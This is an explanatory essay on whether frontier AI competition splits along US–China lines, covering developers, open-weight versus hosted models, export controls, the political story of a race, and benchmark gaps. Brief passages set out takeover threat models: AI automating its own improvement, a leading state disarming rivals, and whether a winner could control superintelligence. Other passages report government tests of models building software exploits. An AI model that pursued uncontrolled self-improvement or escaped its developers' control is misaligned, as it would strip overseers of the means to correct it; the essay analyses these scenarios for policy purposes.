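# Whether Frontier AI Competition Follows National Lines, and How Models Cross Borders and Languages

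## What would it mean for AI competition to follow national lines?

General-purpose AI models write text and software, answer questions, and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. A few companies train the most capable ones, called frontier models, and nearly all of those companies are based in the United States or China. Politicians and journalists often describe the competition among these companies as a race between the two countries.

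That description implies several things: that American companies mostly try to beat Chinese ones and vice versa, that each side builds with its own people, money and machines, that governments keep the other side out, and that customers everywhere else choose one side's models. Any of these could be true without the others, so it helps to treat the question as a matter of degree. Competition follows national lines to the extent that knowing only a company's or customer's country lets you guess whom it competes with, what it builds with, which models it may use and which it does use.

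### The companies and their models

Thirteen developers made up most of the field in early December 2026.

| Headquarters | Developer | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| United States | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| United States | Google | Gemini 4 series (Carbon, Argon, Neon, Hydrogen) |
| United States | Meta | Muse Wonder |
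| United States | xAI | Grok 4.7 |
| United States | Amazon | Ergo |
| China | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen4 Max |
| China | Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5.4 |
| China | MiniMax | M4 |
| China | ByteDance | Seed series |
| France | Mistral | Large 4 |

The list goes out of date quickly. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a resurgence at Google, and notable releases from Alibaba and Moonshot, all within less than four weeks in November. Several of the other names appear in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a digest by the Chinese technology site IT之家 of the rankings on Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. Tencent and Xiaomi also have models in those rankings, so the Chinese part of the table could be longer. MiniMax released M4 in the first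 days of December. The Rundown AI reported Amazon's release of Ergo that same week in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), and The Next Web covered the French entry in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

Two reports name different companies behind Grok. Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026) credits the September launch to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) credits xAI with the successor, which was still in training on 10 November.

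By a strict standard, not all thirteen train frontier models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, names those two models as the leaders of the institute's capabilities index. *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026) reports a speech in which Zhu Wenjia, who is in charge of the later stages of training for ByteDance's models, conceded that there was a large gap between ByteDance and what Zhu called the "Frontier Labs". Companies that trail the leaders still belong in the comparison, because competition includes those trying to catch up.

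### Holding a model and using one

A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's output becomes useful. MiniMax (2026) reports that M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, which are essentially its weights. At one byte each, they would fill about 2.7 terabytes. That fits on one ordinary hard drive but is many times the memory of any single AI chip now on sale, so anyone who has the file also needs a cluster of chips, owned or rented, to run the model.

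A developer releases an open-weight model by posting its file for anyone to download. MiniMax did this on 23 October with M3.1 Flash, a smaller model, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). With hosted access, the provider keeps the file, and people use the model over the internet through an app or website, or connect their own programs to it through a programming interface (API). Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 this way, on its paid plans and by API, and reserves a less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, for groups it has vetted, as Linford notes in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026).

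The two arrangements overlap. Any company that downloads an open-weight model can sell hosted access to it from servers in any country. In early December, MiniMax had promised to post M4's weights, but according to *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, customers could so far use the model only on MiniMax's own servers.

Providers usually charge for hosted models by the token, a word or piece of a word. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) lists M4 at $0.80 per million tokens read and $3.10 per million written. The site's Arena digest lists Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. At those prices, condensing a 10,000-token report into 1,000 tokens would cost about one cent with M4 and twelve cents with Fable 5.2.

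Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters at work on each token, and the result by the number of tokens in the training text. M4 puts 66 billion of its parameters to work on any one token. If MiniMax had trained it on 100 trillion tokens (an assumed figure, for the sake of the sum), the total would be

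6 × (66 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

How quickly a company can perform that many operations depends on how many chips it has and how good they are, so a government that wants to slow another country's AI may well start with chips. Its usual tool is an export control, a law that forbids sending a listed item or technology abroad or requires a licence to do so. US law also treats some disclosures within the country as exports. An American company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national in California, for example, has made a "deemed export".

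Who can take a model away from its users depends on whether they hold the weights or only send questions to a server. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 as a hosted model. Three days later the US government placed it under export controls and users lost access, as Willison recounts in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026). Anyone who had built a product on Fable 5 could no longer run the model, because customers never held the weights.

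Suppose the Chinese government had ordered MiniMax to withdraw M3.1 Flash three days after its release. MiniMax could have deleted the download page and shut down its own service, but every copy that others had already downloaded would have kept working. Other governments could still make it illegal to use such a copy on their territory, but they could not switch it off remotely. The holder of a copy has this security, but must find the chips to run it and make any improvements to it.

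Cognition, an American company that makes coding tools, built its SWE-2.1 model by further training an open-weight model from Moonshot, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. A customer of Fable 5.2 could not train that model further without Anthropic's help.

### Four questions that evidence can answer

The models a company chooses for comparison, the timing of its releases and its prices show which rivals it is trying to beat. When M4 came out, MiniMax's head of developer relations, Ryan Lee, would not promise that the next version would surpass Claude Opus 5.5, but said that the gap would keep shrinking, IT之家 reports. MiniMax's technical report compares M4 with other open-weight models on 30 tests, and only Kimi K3.1 Pro, from another Chinese company, beats it on any of them. So within days of the launch, MiniMax was measuring itself against both an American rival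 and a Chinese one.

If the two strongest developers are both in San Francisco, each will compete with the other because it is the closest competitor, whatever either thinks of China, so their rivalry is poor evidence of whether competition follows national lines. The informative cases are those in which a company has a domestic and a foreign rival of about equal strength and visibly cares more about one of them. It would also be informative if companies in one country pooled their resources against the other country's. ByteDance, for one, has not. Zhu said that it had put no money into any other company that builds general-purpose models, so as to keep its computing power and data together. But techniques do spread between Chinese companies. In the same speech, Zhu described how DeepSeek had adopted and extended a ByteDance idea for passing information between a model's layers.

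Another question is whether a developer's staff, money and chips come from one country. Zhu said that ByteDance had used Chinese-made chips for the pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) of Seed-OSS, an open-weight series from 2025. MiniMax runs M4 for customers on Huawei's Ascend 950DT (TechNode, *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support*, 2026). These examples don't establish that Chinese AI in general now runs on Chinese chips. A company can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another, and ByteDance may have used different chips for its other models. Zhu said that Chinese chips may provide key support for large-scale training in future. The answers may well differ between training and daily use, and between chips, staff and money.

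Another consideration is whether the rules on access, in both laws and companies' terms of service, sort people by country. A rule does this if it depends on a customer's passport, address or parent company. A rule that depends on what the customer wants to do with the model, or on vetting like Anthropic's for Mythos 5.2, does not necessarily do so, although vetting could still favour applicants from one country in practice. The evidence includes both the wording of a rule and who ends up with access once companies have worked out how to comply, since a company that cannot reliably tell its foreign users from its domestic ones may cut off more people than the rule names.

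Whether users choose models by country is probably the hardest of the four questions to measure. Arena's voters do not see who made the answers they compare, so their votes are some evidence of quality but very little evidence of national loyalty. Market shares reflect the choices of people who do know who made the model, but they also depend on price, language and availability. A company that uses a Chinese model because its country offers no others has not shown a national preference. Cognition's use of a Moonshot base may show an American company disregarding nationality, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether a similarly strong American open-weight model was available at the time. The clearest sign of national choice would be users paying more, or accepting worse answers, to have a model from a particular country.

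### What "American" or "Chinese" can refer to

All four questions depend on a developer or a user having a country, but often there is more than one reasonable answer. A data table that accompanies Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* lists the country of each model's developer. For Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, it lists the developer as Google DeepMind and the country as the United Kingdom, where DeepMind has its head office. Most people would call Gemini American because Google is, and that is also correct.

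An AI company can be tied to a country in at least five ways. The location of its headquarters largely determines which government can give it orders. Its owners receive the profits and can replace the management. Its staff have the know-how and take it with them when they leave. The authorities where the computers it uses are located can inspect them or cut their power. Its users may live in one country and be citizens of another.

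A company's nationality could be judged by its headquarters, owners, researchers, data centres or customers. For many companies, most of these criteria give the same country, so it is easy to overlook that they are separate. They would give five different countries for an invented company called Halcyon, which has its headquarters in Singapore. American investment funds own most of its shares, and most of its researchers are Chinese citizens. It trains and runs its model in a data centre in Malaysia, and its largest customer is a chain of hospitals in Brazil.

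Suppose a government wants to restrict the supply of advanced chips to "foreign AI companies". Halcyon would count as Malaysian if the rule went by where the chips will be installed, Singaporean if it went by headquarters, and American if it went by ownership. If Halcyon opened a laboratory in California and moved its researchers there, American suppliers who showed them controlled technology could be making deemed exports to China, even though Americans own most of the company's shares and the technology never left California.

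The hospitals worry instead that, while they use Halcyon's hosted service, an order from Singapore to the company or from Malaysia to the data centre could cut them off. If Halcyon publishes the weights and the hospitals run a copy in São Paulo, the computers and the users are both in Brazil. Neither order could then cut them off, even though Halcyon's owners, headquarters and researchers' nationalities haven't changed.

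Even rivalries between companies are hard to classify by country. Suppose Halcyon most wants to beat DeepSeek. By headquarters, this is a contest between Singapore and China. By ownership, it is between America and China, and by the researchers' citizenship, there are Chinese scientists on both sides. Most writing about the AI race classifies companies by headquarters, as the table of developers above does. That works well enough until a law or a dispute depends on one of the other four criteria.

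## Are AI developers racing foreign rivals or each other?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and several other critics argue that the main contest in AI is among American companies, and that Americans invented most of the story of a national race. The critics and those who believe in that race agree that American and Chinese companies compete for customers. They disagree about whether the two countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable still.

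### Two accounts of the race

The case for a race between states rests on what the winner could gain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". In this view, AI systems will at some point do most AI research. The leader's systems would then improve their own successors faster than human researchers could, and its lead would grow. Next, the leader would use its AI to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, or missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. It could then disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and shut down their AI programmes for good.

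A short lead might be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an estimate that AI will probably squeeze a century of technological progress into a decade unless countries agree to slow down. At ten times the present pace, a country with a three-month lead would be ahead by the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at today's rate.

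On this account, the companies' own motives matter little because a government can direct them once the stakes are high enough. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* describes a Chinese system that deliberately ties corporate incentives to national goals and makes it seriously risky for companies to fail to serve the party. Washington can also act quickly, as when it put Anthropic's Fable 5 under export controls three days after release. Some developers share the fear of China. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called China the country with "the greatest likelihood of surpassing" the United States in AI and described its government as autocratic.

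The doctrine depends on two assumptions that many people reject. One is that the lead would last. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that Chinese developers would probably follow closely behind an American superintelligence, much as other countries followed America to the atomic bomb. The other is that the winner could control what it had built. If it couldn't, coming first would not protect it.

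Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, give the rival account in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an essay written some time after July 2025. They argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, that the country's top leaders have not made it a national target, and that nobody has found signs of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Meanwhile, American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AGI. They say these companies are racing one another and using fear of Chinese AGI to justify the race.

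If Chinese companies gave up AI, American companies that were racing China could relax, but companies racing each other would carry on at much the same speed. Planned spending fits the second account fairly well, because it is far more than American companies would need merely to keep up with China. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) says China was reportedly preparing to spend $295 billion on AI and data centres over five years, which is $59 billion a year, or about an eleventh as much. The comparison is rough, since it sets four companies' plans against a national programme and leaves out what Chinese companies spend themselves.

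### How companies and officials used the story

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies then used those fears. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, testifying before the Senate about the misuse of Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

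Military contractors made a similar argument. The data company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Alexandr Wang, then its head, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Al Majalla reports estimates that American companies spent $471 billion from 2013 to 2024, while Chinese companies spent $119 billion. Wang may have been referring to government budgets, however.

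By 2023 the idea was a regular part of congressional debate. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which most of the witnesses came from the technology industry. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia asked senators to balance security against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran the company DeepMedia, warned them not to copy Chinese regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese developers were building the Communist Party's values into AI, and wanted American AI to strengthen open societies. Leach concludes that senators adopted the industry's way of thinking. That may be right, but the paper gives representative quotations rather than counts, and Coons could easily have held this view without the industry's influence.

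Presidents Biden and Trump both accepted that the US was in a race with China, but they adopted opposite policies on chip exports. Biden's officials tried to cut off China's supply of advanced chips so that it would not reach AGI first. Trump's adviser David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which requires selling chips abroad. Companies' positions match their business interests. Nvidia, which profits from exports, calls the controls misguided. Anthropic, which sells no chips, favours controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors. Either company may be sincere, but the goal of beating China can evidently be used to justify both restricting chip exports and expanding them.

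The argument that America must beat China in AI has been especially useful against regulation. In 2024 a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer found that OpenAI's advice to the White House on its 2025 AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). In July 2025 Trump declared at an event named "Winning the AI Race" that "America is going to win it", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*. He was still saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

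This history explains why companies would promote the story whether or not it was accurate, but it doesn't show whether it is, because people also profit from true claims. The critics are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. The Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and Rendall and colleagues quote him for the claim that US-associated actors constructed the story almost entirely.

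### Are there two contestants with the same goal?

The United States and China are racing to AGI only if both are trying to build it and each adjusts its effort to what the other does.

China has companies that can take part in the race. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make frontier or near-frontier models. Several other Chinese developers have since joined DeepSeek at that level, although all of them still trail the best American models. The Chinese government is less clearly in the race. A government-led AGI project would have to gather the country's scarce computing power in one place, and Transformer reports no concerted move in Beijing to do so.

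China's official documents are mostly about using AI. The AI+ Initiative, the country's broadest AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry, help the economy and offset the effects of an ageing and shrinking population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These technologies enrich whole economies over decades, and a country can gain a great deal from them without having invented them.

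China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That is a weak commitment, and the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean AI with many uses, such as current chatbots. Translating it as "AGI" may therefore make a plan sound more ambitious than its drafters intended. But commentators can also underestimate China's ambitions. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, agrees that China is ahead in applying AI across society, but objects that commentators who praise it for this overlook how little China has played down its wider aims.

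Several Chinese companies want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, discuss it as a goal, and so does Zhipu. They have much less money for it than their American counterparts. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings describes most Chinese developers as competing instead by getting more out of limited chips, giving models away to win users, and putting AI into phones, cars and robots.

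Building robots may be part of pursuing AGI rather than an alternative to it. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao believe that true AGI has to interact with the physical world. China's latest five-year plan makes robotics and other "embodied AI" a target industry. This policy looks like a preference for practical uses and would produce useful robots either way, but it could also be a route to general AI if Zhu and Yao are right.

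The American goal is no clearer. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defined victory by whose technology other countries use. By that definition the two governments want the same thing, since Chinese developers also want the world to build on their models. China's emphasis on adoption is therefore good evidence against a race to superintelligence and fairly good evidence for a contest over markets. American officials have since moved away from Krishnan's view, and by autumn 2026 the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence.

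### Whom do developers react to?

If a company watches one rival above all, its behaviour should change when that rival acts, but release dates are weak evidence of this. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and by 17 November Epoch AI was rating OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about level with it. Such models take months to train, so neither company can have built its model in response to the other's launch, though either could have moved its release date. Alibaba and Moonshot also released models in the same few weeks, so the timing could also suggest a race between an American company and a Chinese one.

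Hiring is more informative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits did so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is a direct account of companies reacting to each other, and they must be recruiting from much the same pool of people. Amodei does not name the companies, and he has an obvious interest in presenting Anthropic as a good influence. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may also praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits care about.

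Prices suggest that the most expensive American models compete only partly with Chinese ones. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs ten times as much as MiniMax's M4 per token read and about thirteen times as much per token written. Anthropic could hardly charge so much more if most of its customers considered M4 a good substitute. At the cheaper end, American companies do respond to Chinese ones. Amazon pitched its open-weight model Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves write that strong open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot changed what American companies, including OpenAI, released openly.

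The United States and China each have domestic AI rivalries unrelated to the other country. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that political action committees aligned with Anthropic and with OpenAI are spending millions of dollars on opposing sides of American elections. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) describes hearing a Chinese academic say in Tokyo that hundreds of small and medium-sized companies in China compete with each other to develop and sell models.

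The clearest reactions to foreign rivals come from governments, and they mostly concern what technology the other side is allowed to have. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and Chinese responses to them provoke further measures. A month after the June order on Anthropic's models, Chinese officials were reportedly considering limits on foreigners' access to some Chinese AI. But the American government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. Rendall and colleagues take that as a sign that it is not consistently racing, since a government that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would be unlikely to sell chips to its rival.

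### Disputes and agreements that cut across the two blocs

The Pentagon designated Anthropic, one of the best American AI developers, a supply-chain risk. It would have had little reason to do so if American developers were instruments of the state. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

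On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood. But in August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

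The dispute partly fits the theory of a race between states, which predicts that a government will try to bring a strategic company under its control. But it also shows that the company was not yet under control, and that the government was willing to penalise a leading American developer in the middle of what it calls a race with China.

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up some kind of protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because America was ahead. After a second summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

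Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks contained such an agreement. The talks are evidence against the bleakest version of the dominance doctrine, in which neither side can gain anything except by winning. They do not disprove a race, since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades.

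Amodei's November essay is hard to place in either camp because he warns that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but also calls for American law to slow American companies down. The proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also pace the development of frontier models and set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei had blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks of AI more acute.

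Anthropic has already slowed down a little on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days.

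In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Amodei answers the objection that China will catch up by saying that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Those ways include three bills in Congress, one of them a Chip Security bill. A US government estimate from the spring put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind. If that gap still held, a six-week delay would use up roughly a sixth of it. OpenAI, by contrast, had already caught up with Anthropic. So the delay hurts Anthropic most against its American rivals, which may be why Amodei wants a law that binds them all. The delay also suggests that fear of China does not determine Anthropic's pace from week to week.

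### Could belief in a race create one?

Even if the critics are right about China today, that could change. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, warn that China may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race takes hold. A simple example, in which each government can either race or hold back, shows how this could happen. The numbers below are invented and represent what each outcome is worth to the United States.

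| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 | 0 |
| United States races | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. If China's payoffs are the same, both governments will race once each thinks the other probably will, even if both prefer mutual restraint. Anyone who convinces them that the other will probably race therefore makes a race more likely, whatever their motive.

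Believers in the dominance doctrine think that racing alone brings permanent supremacy, so they would replace the 2 with, say, a 4. Racing is then worth 1 + 3*p*, which beats 3*p* whatever China intends, and correcting false beliefs about China would not change the decision to race. How much the American story matters therefore depends on how much a government thinks it would gain by winning alone. Someone who expects the winner to lose control of its superintelligence would set the payoff for racing alone well below 2.

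American rhetoric may have affected the debate in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, Transformer reports. This is a single remark, and it concerns a debate among experts rather than a government decision.

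The summits could have the opposite effect if they gave each government reason to think that the other would hold back. An incident channel can help only a little with this, because it carries news of accidents, not of how fast the other side is building. To be confident that the other side was holding back, a government would need some way to check, and Rendall and colleagues identify states' willingness to accept the necessary monitoring as a key issue.

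## How far are Chinese models behind American ones?

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, about four months after American models first reached its level on the broadest available measure. The best American score has since jumped. Other estimates from the second half of 2026 put the gap at anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year, and much of the disagreement is about what to measure.

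### Points and months

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one scale. Two older models set the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

A gap on this scale can be stated in points, by subtracting one score from the other, or in months, by counting the time since the leader first reached the follower's score. K3 came out on 16 July with 157.3 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best American score that day, 162.5, so K3 was 5.2 points behind. OpenAI had first passed 157.3 on 5 March, with GPT-5.4 Pro, which puts K3 133 days behind, or 4.4 months. The points can also be turned into months by dividing them by the yearly rise:

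5.2 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.5 months

The two results nearly match because the American models were close to their trend line in July, but by November they were well above it. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. K3 is 16.7 points below Fable 5.2, which is 14 months of progress at the usual pace. But American companies gained those points in eight months, between 5 March and the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

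Both November figures probably exaggerate the lag, since they compare a November model with a July one. K3 still has the highest score of any Chinese model in Epoch's data, but those data end on 1 September, and Moonshot released a stronger model, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October.

The scores are uncertain, with Epoch AI's 90% range for K3 running from 154.7 to 159.7. K3 would have been seven months behind at release if its true score were at the bottom of that range, and less than three months behind if it were at the top. Errors in the American scores add further uncertainty. In an earlier analysis, Epoch found that every model to lead the index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. K3's gap was therefore close to the smallest on record.

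### Third overall, and far behind at hacking

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, ranked K3 third in the world on its Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the usual lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks". In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI acknowledges that the model's overall performance trails both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

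Within a week, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a much less flattering result for K3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), each task gives the model a known software vulnerability and requires it to build a working attack that exploits it.

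*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on cyberattack tasks and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 24.4%. Unnamed leading American models averaged 76.2%. The highest grade of attack lets the attacker run any code on the target and take full control of it. The American models managed this on 20 of the 41 tasks and K3 on none, so K3's whole score must have come from lesser attacks.

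The two results are compatible because none of the ten tests in the October version of the Intelligence Index measures hacking ability. They cover office work, coding, science questions and long documents, among other things. A model can be good at all of those and poor at hacking, particularly if its developer did little to train it for hacking.

A cyber-only test helps officials judge what an attacker could do with a downloaded copy of K3, but it can't show how far behind China is in general. Converting the result to months would also require knowing when American models first scored 32%. In a separate estimate in July, AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyberattack tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A lag that short can still produce a gap of 44 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of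 AISI's largest recorded jumps that spring, and after a jump like that a follower can be a few months behind and score less than half as much.

K3.1 Pro has done better. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three simulated networks with stronger defences than in its earlier tests. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, so K3.1 Pro reached its level between four and five months later, and AISI judged that the overall gap had "broadly held". On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Neither model got through the hardest network, and the sample is too small to rank them.

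On general tests K3.1 Pro briefly came closer to the top than K3 had. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that on the day of its release it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all on 53. Six weeks later it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap had widened because Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models. The measured gap therefore tends to be smaller just after a Chinese release than just after an American one.

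### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different units. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). K3's score on the Epoch index in July was about 3% below Fable 5's, which was a gap of more than four months. A small percentage difference may take a long time to close, especially on a scale with an arbitrary zero.

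The apparent gap depends at least as much on the choice of benchmark, even within one subject. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic jobs, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and within a point of Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Moonshot AI reported these figures for its own model in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Another coding test, sudo L7, measures judgement. Agents must choose designs, spot hidden risks and recognise when correct code still shouldn't be shipped. On this test, K3.1 Pro scored 16.7% and Opus 5.5 scored 45.6%, according to results published with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*.

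Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not, by training it on similar tasks, and they choose which results to publish. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own announcement. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, more than half, even though Moonshot itself considered Sol stronger overall.

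Developers can't train for questions they have never seen, so private tests are a reasonable check on whether a model ranks highly only because it was tuned to public ones. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports results from a private test in which models produce spreadsheets and other office documents from thousands of input files. K3 came second with an Elo rating of 1543, behind Fable 5 at 1574. By the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons with K3. K3's high ranking therefore did not come only from tuning to public tests.

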